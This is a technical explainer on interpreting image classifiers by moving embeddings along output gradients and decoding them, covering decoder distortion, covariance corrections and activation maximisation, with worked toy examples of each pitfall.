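# Moving a network's embedding along its output gradient to see what it has learned: the method and its pitfalls

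## How an embedding is moved along a gradient and turned back into an image

Gradient perturbation is a way to inspect what a trained image network has learned. The investigator converts an image into a list of numbers (an embedding), shifts those numbers in the direction that most raises one of the network's outputs, and converts the shifted list back into an image. Any difference between the original image and the new one may be something the network responds to. If the network detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, the new image should show a larger heart. If a hospital's marker in the corner grows brighter instead, the network has probably learned a shortcut.

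Older explanation methods mostly produce heat maps that mark the important pixels. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this fails. If every circle in a training set is twice as large as every square, a classifier could separate the two by size and ignore shape. Highlighting pixels would not reveal this, but altering the images to change the classifier's output would, because the squares would grow and the circles would shrink.

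### Networks, decoders and gradients

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Training changes those settings a little at a time until the outputs match the right answers on a collection of examples. An image network takes in pixel values (196,608 for a 256 by 256 colour image, three per pixel) and outputs one or more numbers, such as the probability that the image shows a dog. Each layer of the network turns one list of numbers into another, and the list at any chosen layer is an embedding of the image. All the embeddings a model could have make up its latent space.

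A decoder turns an embedding back into an image. The simplest way to get one is to train an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into an embedding and a decoder reconstructs the image from it. Training reduces the difference between the reconstruction and the original. According to *Autoencoders* (2024), a chapter of MIT lecture notes, the embedding has to be much shorter than the image, because otherwise both halves could copy their input and the model would compress nothing. The chapter also describes what is in effect the crudest form of the method, which is to change one number in the embedding, decode the result, and see how the image differs. Gradient perturbation changes all the numbers at once, in proportion to the gradient of the inspected network's output.

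A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random lists of numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. The trained generator serves as a decoder, often a very good one, but it usually comes without an encoder. Finding the embedding of an existing photograph therefore requires searching for a list of numbers whose image resembles it. This search is called GAN inversion, and Dombrowski and colleagues note that a unique matching list may not exist even for a perfectly trained GAN.

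A diffusion model is trained to predict the random noise that has been added to training images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and subtracting the predicted noise step by step. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) points out that the latent space of a plain diffusion model is as large as the image itself. Two variants have a compact embedding. One removes noise inside an autoencoder's latent space, and the other gives the noise-removing network a short embedding as extra input.

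The gradient of an output that depends on many numbers is a list with one entry per number. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when that number rises and the rest stay fixed. Together, the entries give the direction in which the output increases fastest. Standard software computes the gradient by working backwards through the network's layers, which takes about as much computation as running the network a few times.

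### The procedure

1. Encode the image x to get its embedding z.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the chosen output f with respect to z.
3. Set z′ = z + λg, where the step size λ determines how far the embedding moves. A negative λ lowers the output.
4. Decode both z and z′.
5. Compare the two decoded images.

In the last step, the shifted image has to be compared with the decoded z, not with the original photograph. Decoders lose detail, and a comparison with the photograph would make that loss look like an effect of the shift.

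How much should the output rise? For a short move, the change in f is the sum, over all the numbers in the embedding, of each number's slope times the distance it moved. The slopes are the entries of g and the distances are λ times those same entries, so

f(z + λg) ≈ f(z) + λ‖g‖²

where ‖g‖² is the squared length of the gradient, that is, the sum of its squared entries. A gradient of length 2 and a λ of 0.1 should raise the output by about 0.4. For any λ above zero the predicted change is positive unless the gradient is zero.

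The slope changes between z and z′, but the formula uses the slope at z for the whole step. The resulting error grows with the square of λ. The *Gradient Descent* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning uses the example of x², starting from x = 10, where the slope is 20. The steps go downhill, so the formula predicts a fall of 400 times the step size. With a step size of 0.05, the predicted fall is 20 and the true fall is 19. With 0.2, the predicted fall is 80 and the true fall is 64. With 1.1, the formula predicts a fall of 440, but the step overshoots the minimum and lands at x = −12, so the function rises from 100 to 144.

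By the formula, raising the output by Δ takes a λ of about Δ/‖g‖², which moves the embedding a distance of about Δ/‖g‖. The smaller the gradient, the farther the embedding has to move, and the formula is least reliable for long moves. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) also found, with their one-step version of the method in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, that a λ that works well for one decoder does not carry over to another.

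Instead of taking one long step, Goldwasser and Hooker take many short ones, recomputing the gradient after each and stopping once the output reaches a target. This follows the curve of the function much better, and the intermediate images form a smooth sequence. The search may still stall at a local optimum (a point that no small step improves), follow a fortuitous path that hardly matters for ordinary images, or continue to an extreme output that no ordinary image produces.

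### Whose embedding it is

Everything so far leaves open which model z comes from. There are two possibilities, and they support different conclusions.

In the own-embedding arrangement, z is the list of numbers at some layer of the inspected network itself. The layers after it compute the output from z, so the gradient depends on those layers alone. A decoder, trained afterwards to turn such embeddings back into images, has no influence on the direction and only makes the result visible. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, built a decoder of this kind. They froze a large vision network, fed its embeddings to a diffusion model as extra input, and trained only the diffusion model. Since the vision network never changed, an edit to the embedding is an edit to what that network actually computes. (Their edits follow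 a prepared dictionary of directions instead of the output gradient, but the decoding works the same way.)

An embedding does not determine every detail of an image. In Bender and colleagues' system, pose, layout and texture come from a second code, which they obtain by running the diffusion process backwards from the original image. Without this code, the decoder would return a new image with the edited property rather than an edited version of the original. A viewer therefore cannot attribute every detail of the picture to the embedding. The decoder also returns a picture for z′ even if no image has that embedding. Bender and colleagues guard against this when they rank directions by their effect on a classifier. They put the decoded image back through the networks and count an edit as verified only if the classifier's decision changes and the intended component of the embedding has moved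 in the intended direction.

If z sits just before the final layer, the output is often a weighted sum of its entries. The gradient is then the list of weights, which is the same for every image, and the output rises by exactly λ‖g‖² for any λ. This can be misleading, because the calculated output keeps rising long after z′ has stopped resembling the embedding of any image.

In the borrowed-embedding arrangement, z belongs to a separate autoencoder or generator D, trained independently of the inspected network. The inspected network takes the decoded image as its input, so the method follows the gradient of f(D(z)). Cohen and colleagues use this arrangement, which requires only that gradients can pass through both models. One autoencoder can therefore serve several classifiers, which can be compared on the same X-ray. *CLEAR* (2026) is a more elaborate case, in which a flow model (a relative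 of the diffusion model) steers the latent code of a frozen autoencoder while the classifier evaluates an image estimated from that code at each step.

Here the output is always that of an actual image, which avoids the gap between calculated and real output that arises when the network's own embedding is moved. But the result does not show how the inspected network represents the image internally, and it can contain only features that D can produce. If D blurs away hairline fractures, the pictures will contain none, even when the classifier relies on them.

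*Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) trains a single latent space both to reconstruct an agent's observations and to predict outcomes, then uses a gradient to move a point in that space.

### What the decoder does to the gradient

In the borrowed-embedding arrangement, the decoder affects both the direction in which the embedding moves and the image produced from it, and a short derivation shows how. The image has d pixel values and the embedding has k numbers, with k far smaller than d. The decoder's Jacobian J is a table with d rows and k columns that records how fast each pixel value changes as each embedding number changes. Each column of J can therefore be viewed as an image of the change that appears when one embedding number increases. The pixel gradient, ∇f, is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels of the decoded image.

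The chain rule gives the gradient in latent space as g = Jᵀ∇f, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. Each entry of g measures how well one column of J matches the pixel gradient. Moving the embedding by λg then changes the image, to first order, by J times λg. Putting the two together:

D(z′) − D(z) ≈ λ J Jᵀ ∇f

Applying the same rule directly to the pixels would change the image by λ∇f. For small steps, the two procedures differ only by the factor J Jᵀ.

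Dombrowski and colleagues analyze this factor with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites J as a set of mutually perpendicular image changes. Each has a strength σ, which is how much of that change appears when the embedding moves one unit in the matching direction. Multiplying the pixel gradient by J Jᵀ scales its component along each change by σ². Components the decoder cannot produce have a σ of zero and vanish, while those it produces readily are enlarged by an amount that grows quickly with σ because of the square.

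Suppose a decoder for X-rays produces overall brightness with strength 10 and a thin fracture line with strength 1, and the classifier is ten times as sensitive to the fracture as to the brightness. The factors are the squared strengths, 100 and 1, so the change in brightness in the decoded picture is still ten times as large as the change in the fracture. Someone looking at the picture would wrongly conclude that the classifier mainly uses brightness.

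Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, derive the same factor, J Jᵀ, and describe it as a filter that removes noise from the pixel gradient. They add that it is not a true projection, which would remove what the decoder cannot produce and leave the rest at its original size. J Jᵀ does this only if the columns of J are perpendicular and of length one.

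*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (Pegios, Feragen and colleagues, 2024) partly corrects the distortion by multiplying the latent gradient by the inverse of a matrix built from the decoder's Jacobian. In the simplest case that matrix is JᵀJ, and the image change becomes proportional to J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇f, which is the true projection. In the X-ray example, the fracture would then come out ten times as strong as the brightness, as it should. The paper's full matrix has a further term that discourages moves into regions where the decoder had no training data. The tests on real data used tables of census and credit records, so they don't show how well the correction works on photographs.

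No correction restores the part of the pixel gradient that has vanished, and that part is large. Peng and colleagues, who study attacks that reconstruct private training images, measured how closely pixel gradients align with the changes a generator can produce. An alignment of 1 means that the generator can produce the whole gradient. For two GANs trained on faces, the alignment was only slightly better than for random vectors. A random vector's alignment is about √(k/d), where k is the number of values in the embedding and d is the number in the image. For an embedding of 512 numbers and a 256 by 256 colour image, this is about 0.05.

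The main dispute about this arrangement is whether the loss matters. Dombrowski and colleagues have good reason to welcome it. A classifier trains only on realistic images, so its gradient in unrealistic directions is more or less arbitrary, and an explanation is better without it. But some of what is lost may be real detail that this decoder never learned to produce, and no one can tell from the decoded image alone whether the missing part was arbitrary or real.

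### Why not change the pixels directly

Adding a multiple of ∇f directly to the image, without a decoder, changes the network's output, usually easily, but people see no difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such images adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change r that makes the network assign x + r to a chosen wrong class, and found one that was hard to notice for every network and every image they tried. In one set of 64 photographs, the typical change per pixel value was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network labelled the altered photographs "ostrich". Other networks, including some trained on different data, also misclassified many of the altered images.

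Part of the reason is that changes too small to see in each of some 200,000 pixel values can add up to a large change in the output if every value changes in its most effective direction. Dombrowski and colleagues add a geometric reason. Realistic images fill only a thin sheet, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible images, and the steepest direction toward another class very probably leads off that sheet.

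They tested this on points along a helix in three-dimensional space, where the distance to the manifold is easy to calculate. The upper half of the helix formed one class and the lower half the other. Over 1,000 successful searches with each method, following the gradient in the original space ended at a median distance of 2.34 from the helix, compared with 0.01 in the latent space of a normalising flow (a decoder that can be run exactly in reverse). They also prove that latent steps stay on the manifold as it becomes very thin, provided the decoder is well trained and, for autoencoders and GANs, can produce all of the data. These steps still weight directions within the manifold unevenly.

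On images the contrast is less extreme but still clear. *Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) altered handwritten fours until a classifier labelled them nines, and nines until it labelled them fours. Searching over pixels changed 96.9% of them on average, while searching an autoencoder's latent space changed 29.7%. Some of this difference has little to do with the classifier, since an autoencoder trained on digits rarely changes the black border. A more elaborate pixel search, with penalties that kept the changes few and realistic, changed 15.5% of pixels but took about five times as long as the latent search.

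A decoder doesn't guarantee realistic images either. *Clarity* (2022) reports that latent search produces less noisy images than pixel search, but some are still unrealistic. Pegios and colleagues built a data set with a hole in the middle and found that plain latent steps went straight across the hole in both an autoencoder and a normalising flow. Goldwasser and Hooker describe their own method as essentially an adversarial attack along the data manifold. If the classifier makes a mistake somewhere on the manifold, a latent search can find and exploit it, and the resulting image will still look natural.

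### Two neighbouring methods

Activation maximisation and counterfactual explanation use many of the same techniques as moving an embedding along a gradient. Publications often mix the three methods, although each is used to find something different.

| | Gradient perturbation | Activation maximisation | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The embedding of a given image | Usually random noise or a random embedding | A given image, or its embedding |
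| Objective | Raise or lower one output | Drive one unit or output as high as possible | Get a different answer while changing the image little |
| Stopping rule | A chosen λ or number of steps | No further rise, or a fixed number of steps | The output reaches the target |
| What keeps the image realistic | The decoder, and a short move | Penalties on noise, random shifts of the image, or a generator | A penalty on distance, and often a decoder |
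| Question answered | Which visible changes to this image move the output fastest? | Which input excites this unit most? | What small change to this image would have altered the answer? |

The usual way to find a counterfactual is to minimise the sum of two terms, one for how far the output is from its target and one for how far the new image is from the original. Goldwasser and Hooker drop the second term. They start at the image's embedding, follow the output gradient upward, and stop as soon as the output reaches the target, so their method is gradient perturbation with a counterfactual's stopping rule. They don't have to choose how to weight the two terms, but the result is only the first image along the path that reaches the target and may not be the nearest one that does.

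*Feature Visualization* (2017), an illustrated article on the classifier GoogLeNet, is the standard account of activation maximisation. Optimising an image from noise without constraints produced many high-frequency patterns, which the article relates to adversarial examples. Blurring the image, or jittering it slightly before each step, suppressed much of this patterning. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The article warns that the easiest way to raise the probability of "dog" is often to lower the scores of every other class. An investigator who wants to see dog features should therefore follow the raw score, and the same applies to gradient perturbation.

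The most realistic pictures in the article's survey come from searching a generator's latent space, as in the borrowed-embedding arrangement. But with these pictures, according to the article, it is hard to tell what came from the inspected network and what came from the generator.

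## A two-number example of the method and its three failures

The three functions below are made-up examples, small enough to work through by hand. Each represents a network's raw score for "dog", computed from an embedding of one or two numbers instead of hundreds. An imaginary decoder turns those numbers into photographs of a dog. In all three, the score rises, but someone who looked only at the decoded photographs would draw a false conclusion about the network.

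### A local optimum

Let z be the direction in which the dog faces. At −1 the photograph shows its left profile, at 0 it faces the camera, and at 1 it shows its right profile. The score is

f(z) = −(z² − 1)² + 0.5z

The first term is highest in either profile, and the second adds a mild preference for facing right. The photograph under study shows a dog turned partly to the left, at z = −0.5, with a score of −0.81. The slope of the score is

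f′(z) = −4z(z² − 1) + 0.5

which equals −1 at the starting point. Because the slope is negative, the score rises as z falls, and gradient ascent turns the dog further left. With a step size of 0.1, the first five steps reach −0.60, −0.70, −0.80, −0.86 and −0.90. The search comes to rest near z = −0.93, where the slope is zero and the score is about −0.48.

This is a local optimum. A higher peak, with a score of about 0.51, lies near z = 1.06. A valley with its lowest point at z = −0.13 separates the two peaks, and small uphill steps cannot cross it.

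The decoded photographs show a dog turning left until it stands in profile. The right profile scores about one point higher, but a viewer would conclude from these photographs that the network favours dogs facing left. If the investigator had set a target score of 0, the search would never have reached it, and the viewer might also conclude that no pose of this dog could reach it.

You can find the mistake by trying other starting points. From any z above −0.13, small steps lead to the higher peak, so a dog facing the camera turns right. If poses follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), about 45% of photographs lead to the lower peak. The chance that five photographs picked at random all lead there is about 2%.

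A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, so there may be a great many peaks, and no number of restarts can prove that the search has found the highest. Restarting from a different photograph also explains that photograph rather than the original. Adding small random numbers to the original embedding keeps the search near it, but in this example the starting point would have to shift more than 0.37 to the right to change the outcome.

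Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024) ran into the same problem with puzzles in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*. Their network encodes examples of a puzzle's rule as an embedding, then improves the embedding by gradient ascent. Poor starting points led to different local optima, so they start from the encoder's output and keep the best embedding found during the search, which may not be the last. This suits a search for any embedding that works, but it is less useful to someone inspecting a network, who also needs to know about the peaks the search missed.

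### A fortuitous path

Now let the embedding have two numbers, z₁ for the length of the dog's muzzle and z₂ for a colour tint over the whole photograph. The two vary independently, and the score is

f(z₁, z₂) = z₁ + 5z₂

Across ordinary photographs, muzzle length has a standard deviation of 1 and tint has a standard deviation of 0.1. Each number contributes its squared slope times its variance to the variance of the score. This contribution is 1 for muzzle length and 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 for tint, so muzzle length causes 80% of the variation in the score.

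The gradient is (1, 5), regardless of these spreads. Tint makes up 25/26 of its squared length. Raising the score by 2 requires a step size of 2/26, or about 0.077.

| | Muzzle length (z₁) | Tint (z₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation in ordinary photographs | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share of the score's variance | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the squared gradient | 4% | 96% |
| Gradient step that raises the score by 2 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
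| The same step in standard deviations | 0.08 | 3.8 |
| Covariance-corrected step (explained below) | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| The same step in standard deviations | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The decoded photograph is heavily tinted, but the dog's muzzle hasn't changed. If tint is normally distributed and the original photograph was average, only about 6 photographs in 100,000 are tinted this strongly. A viewer would conclude that the network recognises dogs by tint. The search has taken a fortuitous path, raising the score through a feature that has a steep slope but barely varies in ordinary photographs.

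### Why the gradient depends on units

The gradient points in the direction where the score rises most per unit of distance, and distance in latent space depends on the units of each number. Suppose a programmer stores the tint as u = 10z₂ and adjusts the decoder and network to match. Every photograph's score stays the same, but the formula becomes z₁ + 0.5u and the gradient becomes (1, 0.5). Muzzle length now accounts for 80% of the squared gradient, up from 4%.

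Multiplying a coordinate by c divides its slope by c. A step along the new slope, converted back to the old units, is smaller by a factor of c². With c = 10, the tint moves a hundredth as far for the same step size.

Pegios and colleagues measure distance by how much the decoded image changes or, in a second version, by how much the classifier's internal representation changes. Neither measure necessarily helps in the tint example. If one unit of muzzle length and one unit of tint change the pixels equally and independently, the image-based correction leaves the gradient at (1, 5). That example needs a measure of distance based on how much ordinary photographs vary.

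### Multiplying by the covariance

The covariance matrix Σ is a table with the variance of each embedding number on its diagonal and, elsewhere, the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. The correction replaces the gradient g with Σg:

z′ = z + Δ · Σg / (gᵀΣg)

Here Δ is the desired rise, and dividing by gᵀΣg makes the predicted rise equal Δ. In the tint example, Σg is (1, 0.05) and gᵀΣg is 1.25, so a rise of 2 requires a step of (1.6, 0.08). The decoded dog has a clearly longer muzzle and a slight tint. When the embedding numbers are normally distributed, this step is also the average difference between ordinary photographs whose scores differ by 2.

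The formula comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, were concerned that researchers read the weights of a linear classifier as a map of where a brain signal occurs. In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the interference. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the weights are 1 and −1. They are equally large, although the second sensor records none of the signal.

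For a linear model the gradient is the list of weights, so the same thing can happen in a decoded image. Suppose the brightness of a dog's coat in a photograph depends on its true shade and the lighting, and the brightness of the background depends only on the lighting. A network can recover the coat's true shade by subtracting the background brightness from the coat brightness. Moving along its gradient would lighten the coat and darken the background. A viewer would then take dark backgrounds for evidence of a dog, even though background brightness is unrelated to the score across ordinary photographs.

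Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It improves a prediction even though it is unrelated to the thing predicted. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out how large its weight can be in a two-feature problem. The ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's is −cs₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. If c is 0.8 and s₂ is a tenth of s₁, the suppressor's weight is eight times the informative feature's in magnitude.

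Haufe and colleagues distinguish the weights, which extract a signal, from the pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. They prove that for a single output the pattern is Σw divided by the variance of the output, where w is the list of weights. For the muzzle and tint, the pattern is (0.8, 0.04) per point of score, which is the corrected step again. In the sensor example, the pattern's value for the second sensor is exactly zero.

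They also tested the formula on 100 simulated data sets with 64 channels and a known pattern. The classifiers' weights had correlations of 0.44 to 0.76 with the true pattern, depending on the type of classifier, while the patterns computed from those weights had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. The simulated data came from a linear model, which favours the formula.

There is also some evidence from inside real image networks. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) inserted features such as timestamps into photographs of skin lesions, then compared a network's embeddings of each picture with and without the feature. The difference gave the feature's true direction in latent space. In all 13 convolutional layers and on all three data sets, the pattern was closer to this direction than the weights of a classifier trained to detect the feature were. The classifier's weights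 were better at telling the two groups of images apart.

### What the correction assumes

Like the uncorrected step, the corrected one is exact only if the output is linear in the embedding. For nonlinear models, Haufe and colleagues expect an exact formula only in very special cases and suggest a regression instead. An investigator could record the scores of many photographs and regress each embedding number on the score. But this gives one average pattern for the whole collection and no longer explains a particular photograph.

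The covariance also has to be estimated from many images, because an embedding of 512 numbers has 131,328 separate variances and covariances. Those images should resemble the ones the network will be used on. If the investigator uses studio portraits and the network will be used on phone snapshots, the correction will favour whatever varies among studio portraits.

Correlated features are a more serious problem. Suppose a network scores dogs by muzzle length alone, but dogs with long muzzles usually have large ears. The gradient step correctly leaves the ears unchanged. The corrected step enlarges them, because ear size and the score rise together in ordinary photographs, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the network uses ear size. Both steps are worth decoding, because the correction can introduce this false impression even as it removes another kind.

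Moving along the weights w sometimes gives visibly the same result as moving along Σw. Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, built a linear classifier into an autoencoder's latent space and altered images of faces by moving in each direction. The two sets of decoded images were indistinguishable, probably because training pulls the embedding numbers towards a standard normal distribution. This gives them similar spreads, so multiplying by Σ barely changes the direction. The numbers in an ordinary classifier's embedding may not have similar spreads.

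### An extreme output

In the last example a single number z makes the dog's coat shaggier. Beyond z = 3 the imaginary decoder also curls the hair into tight whorls, to which another part of the network responds:

f(z) = z + max(0, z − 3)²

If z has a standard normal distribution, the squared term is zero for 99.87% of photographs. Deleting it would change the score's variance by less than 0.2%.

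An investigator who wants an unmistakable picture might set a target score of 12. Solving z + (z − 3)² = 12 gives z = (5 + √37)/2, or about 5.54. At that point shagginess contributes 5.54 to the score and the whorls contribute 6.46, or 54% of the total. The decoded dog is covered in whorls, and the viewer concludes that the network is mainly a detector of whorls. That is true for this picture, but only about one in 67 million ordinary photographs would be this far out.

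At an output this extreme, parts of the network that are normally inactive can dominate. The covariance correction cannot prevent this. An embedding with only one number has only one direction that increases the output, so the problem is how far the search went rather than its direction.

It helps to know the usual range of scores before choosing a target. The highest score among 10,000 ordinary photographs would typically be about 4.5, so a target of 12 is too high. A target of 2 would stop the search before any whorls appeared. Another warning sign would be visible in a graph of the score along the path, where the slope is 1 up to z = 3 and then rises to about 6 by the end.

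### What raises a score and what usually makes it high

Turning the dog to the left, tinting the photograph and curling the coat all raise the score, so the decoded photographs accurately show the function's sensitivity, meaning how its output responds when a given feature of a given image changes. But whether tint is the usual cause of a high score depends on which images the network receives as well as on the network.

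A gradient cannot settle a claim of that kind, because it depends only on the network and the starting embedding. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about weights. The same weights could be cancelling noise shared by two correlated features or, if the features are independent, adding up two separate pieces of evidence, and nobody can tell which from the weights alone.

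Sensitivity may still be the more useful thing to know. Suppose the owners of the dog classifier switch to a camera whose tint varies ten times as much as before, with a standard deviation of 1. Tint now causes 25/26 of the variation in the score, exactly its share of the squared gradient. Although the heavily tinted photograph was misleading about the old camera, the owners could have used it to predict that tint would cause most of the variation with the new one.

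## Images that most excite a unit, found by searching a generator's latent space

The search that covered the dog in whorls went wrong because it pushed the score far beyond its ordinary range. Activation maximisation does this by design, raising the value of one unit as high as possible. A unit is a single number inside the network or, in many studies, a channel, which is one detector that the network applies at every position in the image.

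### From pixels to codes

The earliest versions of the method changed pixels directly, which produced noisy images. *Feature Visualization* traces part of this noise to layers that skip pixels or merge small blocks of them, because these layers leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Blurring removes real edges along with the noise. Jittering, often combined with small rotations and changes of scale, favours patterns that survive such changes. The article's own images also depend on adjusting the strengths of wave patterns instead of individual pixels, with the waves rescaled so that fine detail no longer dominates.

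The article orders these remedies by strength. With the strongest, which include a trained generator, the pictures may show things that merely accompany what the unit detects.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched the input of such a generator. Theirs had learned to reconstruct photographs from the 4,096 numbers at one layer of CaffeNet, a classifier for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. Its training rewarded three things: pixels close to the original's, similar responses inside CaffeNet, and success at fooling a discriminator. With a(x) for the unit's activation on image x, G for the generator and z for the code, the search looks for the z that maximises

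a(G(z)) − λ‖z‖

Here λ is a penalty weight, not a step size. This is the borrowed-embedding arrangement even when the inspected network is CaffeNet, because the gradient reaches z through the generator.

To keep the code reasonable, the search lightly penalizes its length (λ = 0.005) and clips each number in it to between zero and three times that number's standard deviation across ordinary photographs. The lower limit is zero because that layer of CaffeNet never outputs a negative number. Clipping improved the pictures substantially, but it treats each number separately, so it would allow a code with all 4,096 numbers at their upper limits, which no photograph is likely to produce.

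The choice of layer also mattered. Codes from CaffeNet's earlier, convolutional layers produced pictures filled with repeated fragments. Each number in such a code affects only a small patch, and nothing in the search controls whether the picture contains one robin or four. In codes from the later layer, each number can affect the whole picture, and the search produced single, well-formed objects.

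Nguyen and colleagues chose the penalty weight, step size and number of steps by trying random settings and keeping those that gave the best-looking pictures. They found no correlation between how strongly a picture excited its unit and how recognisable it was. A lifelike picture is therefore no better evidence of what excites the unit than an ugly one with the same activation.

### What the generator contributes

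Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers to test whether the realism comes from the inspected network or from the generator. Each had 2,000 classes, 1,000 of ordinary photographs and 1,000 of the same photographs altered. For the first classifier, the altered photographs were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order; for the second, their colour channels were swapped; for the third, they were blurred. With the same generator throughout, the images generated for units of ordinary classes mostly showed coherent objects in natural colours, while those for units of altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail.

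This is good evidence that the generator does not impose whole shapes and natural colours regardless of the network, but it is weaker evidence about particular details. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a picture made for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. But the generator learned from photographs in which lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so it may add grass to any lawn mower it draws. None of the three alterations separated an object from its usual surroundings.

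The generator also limits which images can appear. It drew human and animal faces poorly, so the pictures for face-detecting units were poor too. Picture quality fell when the inspected network's design differed from CaffeNet's, and it fell further for a 50-layer network than for GoogLeNet. A difference in sharpness between two networks' pictures may therefore reflect how closely each network resembles CaffeNet more than what each has learned.

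The paper's most convincing use of the method was on a network that sorts videos into 101 human activities. Videos synthesised for its output units jumped from frame to frame, which suggested that the network did not use the order of the frames. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling the frames of a real video, which barely changed the network's classification.

### Adding realism and noise to the search

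The generator did not solve the problem of local optima. A follow-up paper, *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016), reports searches for images that excite the unit for cardoons, thistle-like relatives of the artichoke. Searches from different random codes kept arriving at nearly the same picture, a close-up of a flowering plant against a green background. The nine training photographs that excited the unit most looked much the same. Cardoon photographs picked at random were far more varied, so the picture was misleading as a guide to the whole class, although it accurately showed what excites the unit most.

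The follow-up changes the goal from finding a peak to drawing samples. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x given a class c is proportional to p(x) p(c | x), where p(x) measures how realistic the image is and p(c | x) is the classifier's output. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each term contributes its own gradient. Applied to codes, the update is

z_new = z + ε₁(R(z) − z) + ε₂ ∇ log p(c | G(z)) + noise of standard deviation ε₃

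The first added term is for realism. R is a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from codes, and R(z) − z points from an unusual code towards a more ordinary one. For example, suppose ordinary codes are single numbers that follow a standard normal distribution, and the training noise has variance σ². The best denoiser then returns z/(1 + σ²), so (R(z) − z)/σ² equals −z/(1 + σ²). For small σ this is close to −z, the exact slope of the log probability.

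The middle term raises the log probability of the class, which qualifies the advice to follow the raw score. The gradient of the probability itself is the log probability's gradient multiplied by the probability, so at a probability of 0.001 it is a thousandth as large, and the search barely moves. Using the log probability avoids this, but the search can still succeed by lowering other classes' scores. *Feature Visualization* reports that a strong generative model can fix that problem.

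Noise is supposed to make the pictures varied. The right amount keeps the search from settling at one peak and makes it visit codes in proportion to their probability. In the sampling formula behind the update, the variance of the noise is twice the step size, so a step size of 1 requires a standard deviation of about 1.4. But the version that gave the best pictures used a class weight of 1, a realism weight of 0.00001 and noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁷, which is practically none. More noise often made the pictures worse and did not reliably make the search move faster between different pictures.

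Most of the variety came from the realism term. Nguyen and colleagues found that, at the same tiny noise level, the search moved between different pictures much faster with the term than without it. In this version, R turns the code into a picture and encodes that picture again, which tends to pull an unrealistic code back towards a realistic one. The term's weight has to be small, because a large weight produced generic pictures that no longer belonged to the class.

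A single maximum shows only one kind of image that excites a unit, so finding a varied set can change the conclusion about what the unit detects. Earlier researchers had labelled unit 196 in one layer of a classifier a face detector. The new search produced human and dog faces for it, as well as things that hardly resemble faces, such as the windows of a house.

### Codes that leave the decoder's range

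In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) used the same search to inspect a layer inside an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. This diffusion model removes noise in an autoencoder's latent space. The noise-removing network takes a latent code as input, so they optimised the code directly and used the decoder only to display the result. Sending the gradient through the decoder as well would have been about ten times slower.

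Most values in this latent space lie between −3 and 3, because the model scales its codes to roughly a standard normal distribution. The decoder saw few values outside that range in training, and turns them into oversaturated, overexposed pictures. Szokalski and Modrzejewski added two penalties:

range penalty = mean of max(0, |z| − 3)²

moment penalty = |mean of z| + |standard deviation of z − 1|

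In the first formula, a value of 3.2 adds 0.04 to the average, while a value of 5 adds 4. The second formula keeps the code's overall mean near 0 and its spread near 1. The range penalty has a weight of 0.5 because higher weights made the colours greyer.

Neither formula depends on how the values are arranged. A code of independent draws from a standard normal distribution would incur almost no penalty, even though it would not represent a coherent scene. The starting point therefore mattered a great deal. On every channel the researchers tested, searches from random noise ended in noise, so they started instead from a picture that the diffusion model had made while they amplified the unit under study. This choice probably also influenced which peak the search reached.

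Researchers applied the method to single channels and to features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's numbers as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at once, so that each entry tends to stand for one thing. One raw channel produced a jumble of eyes, paws, fur and feathers. One sparse feature produced coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, whatever the random seed. The training images that excited this feature shared a diagonal composition but no object, and the composition is easy to miss in a set of unrelated pictures.

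Even with the penalties, a code with ordinary values can produce an extreme output. The diagonal feature reached 10.6, although its highest activation in normal operation was between 3 and 4.

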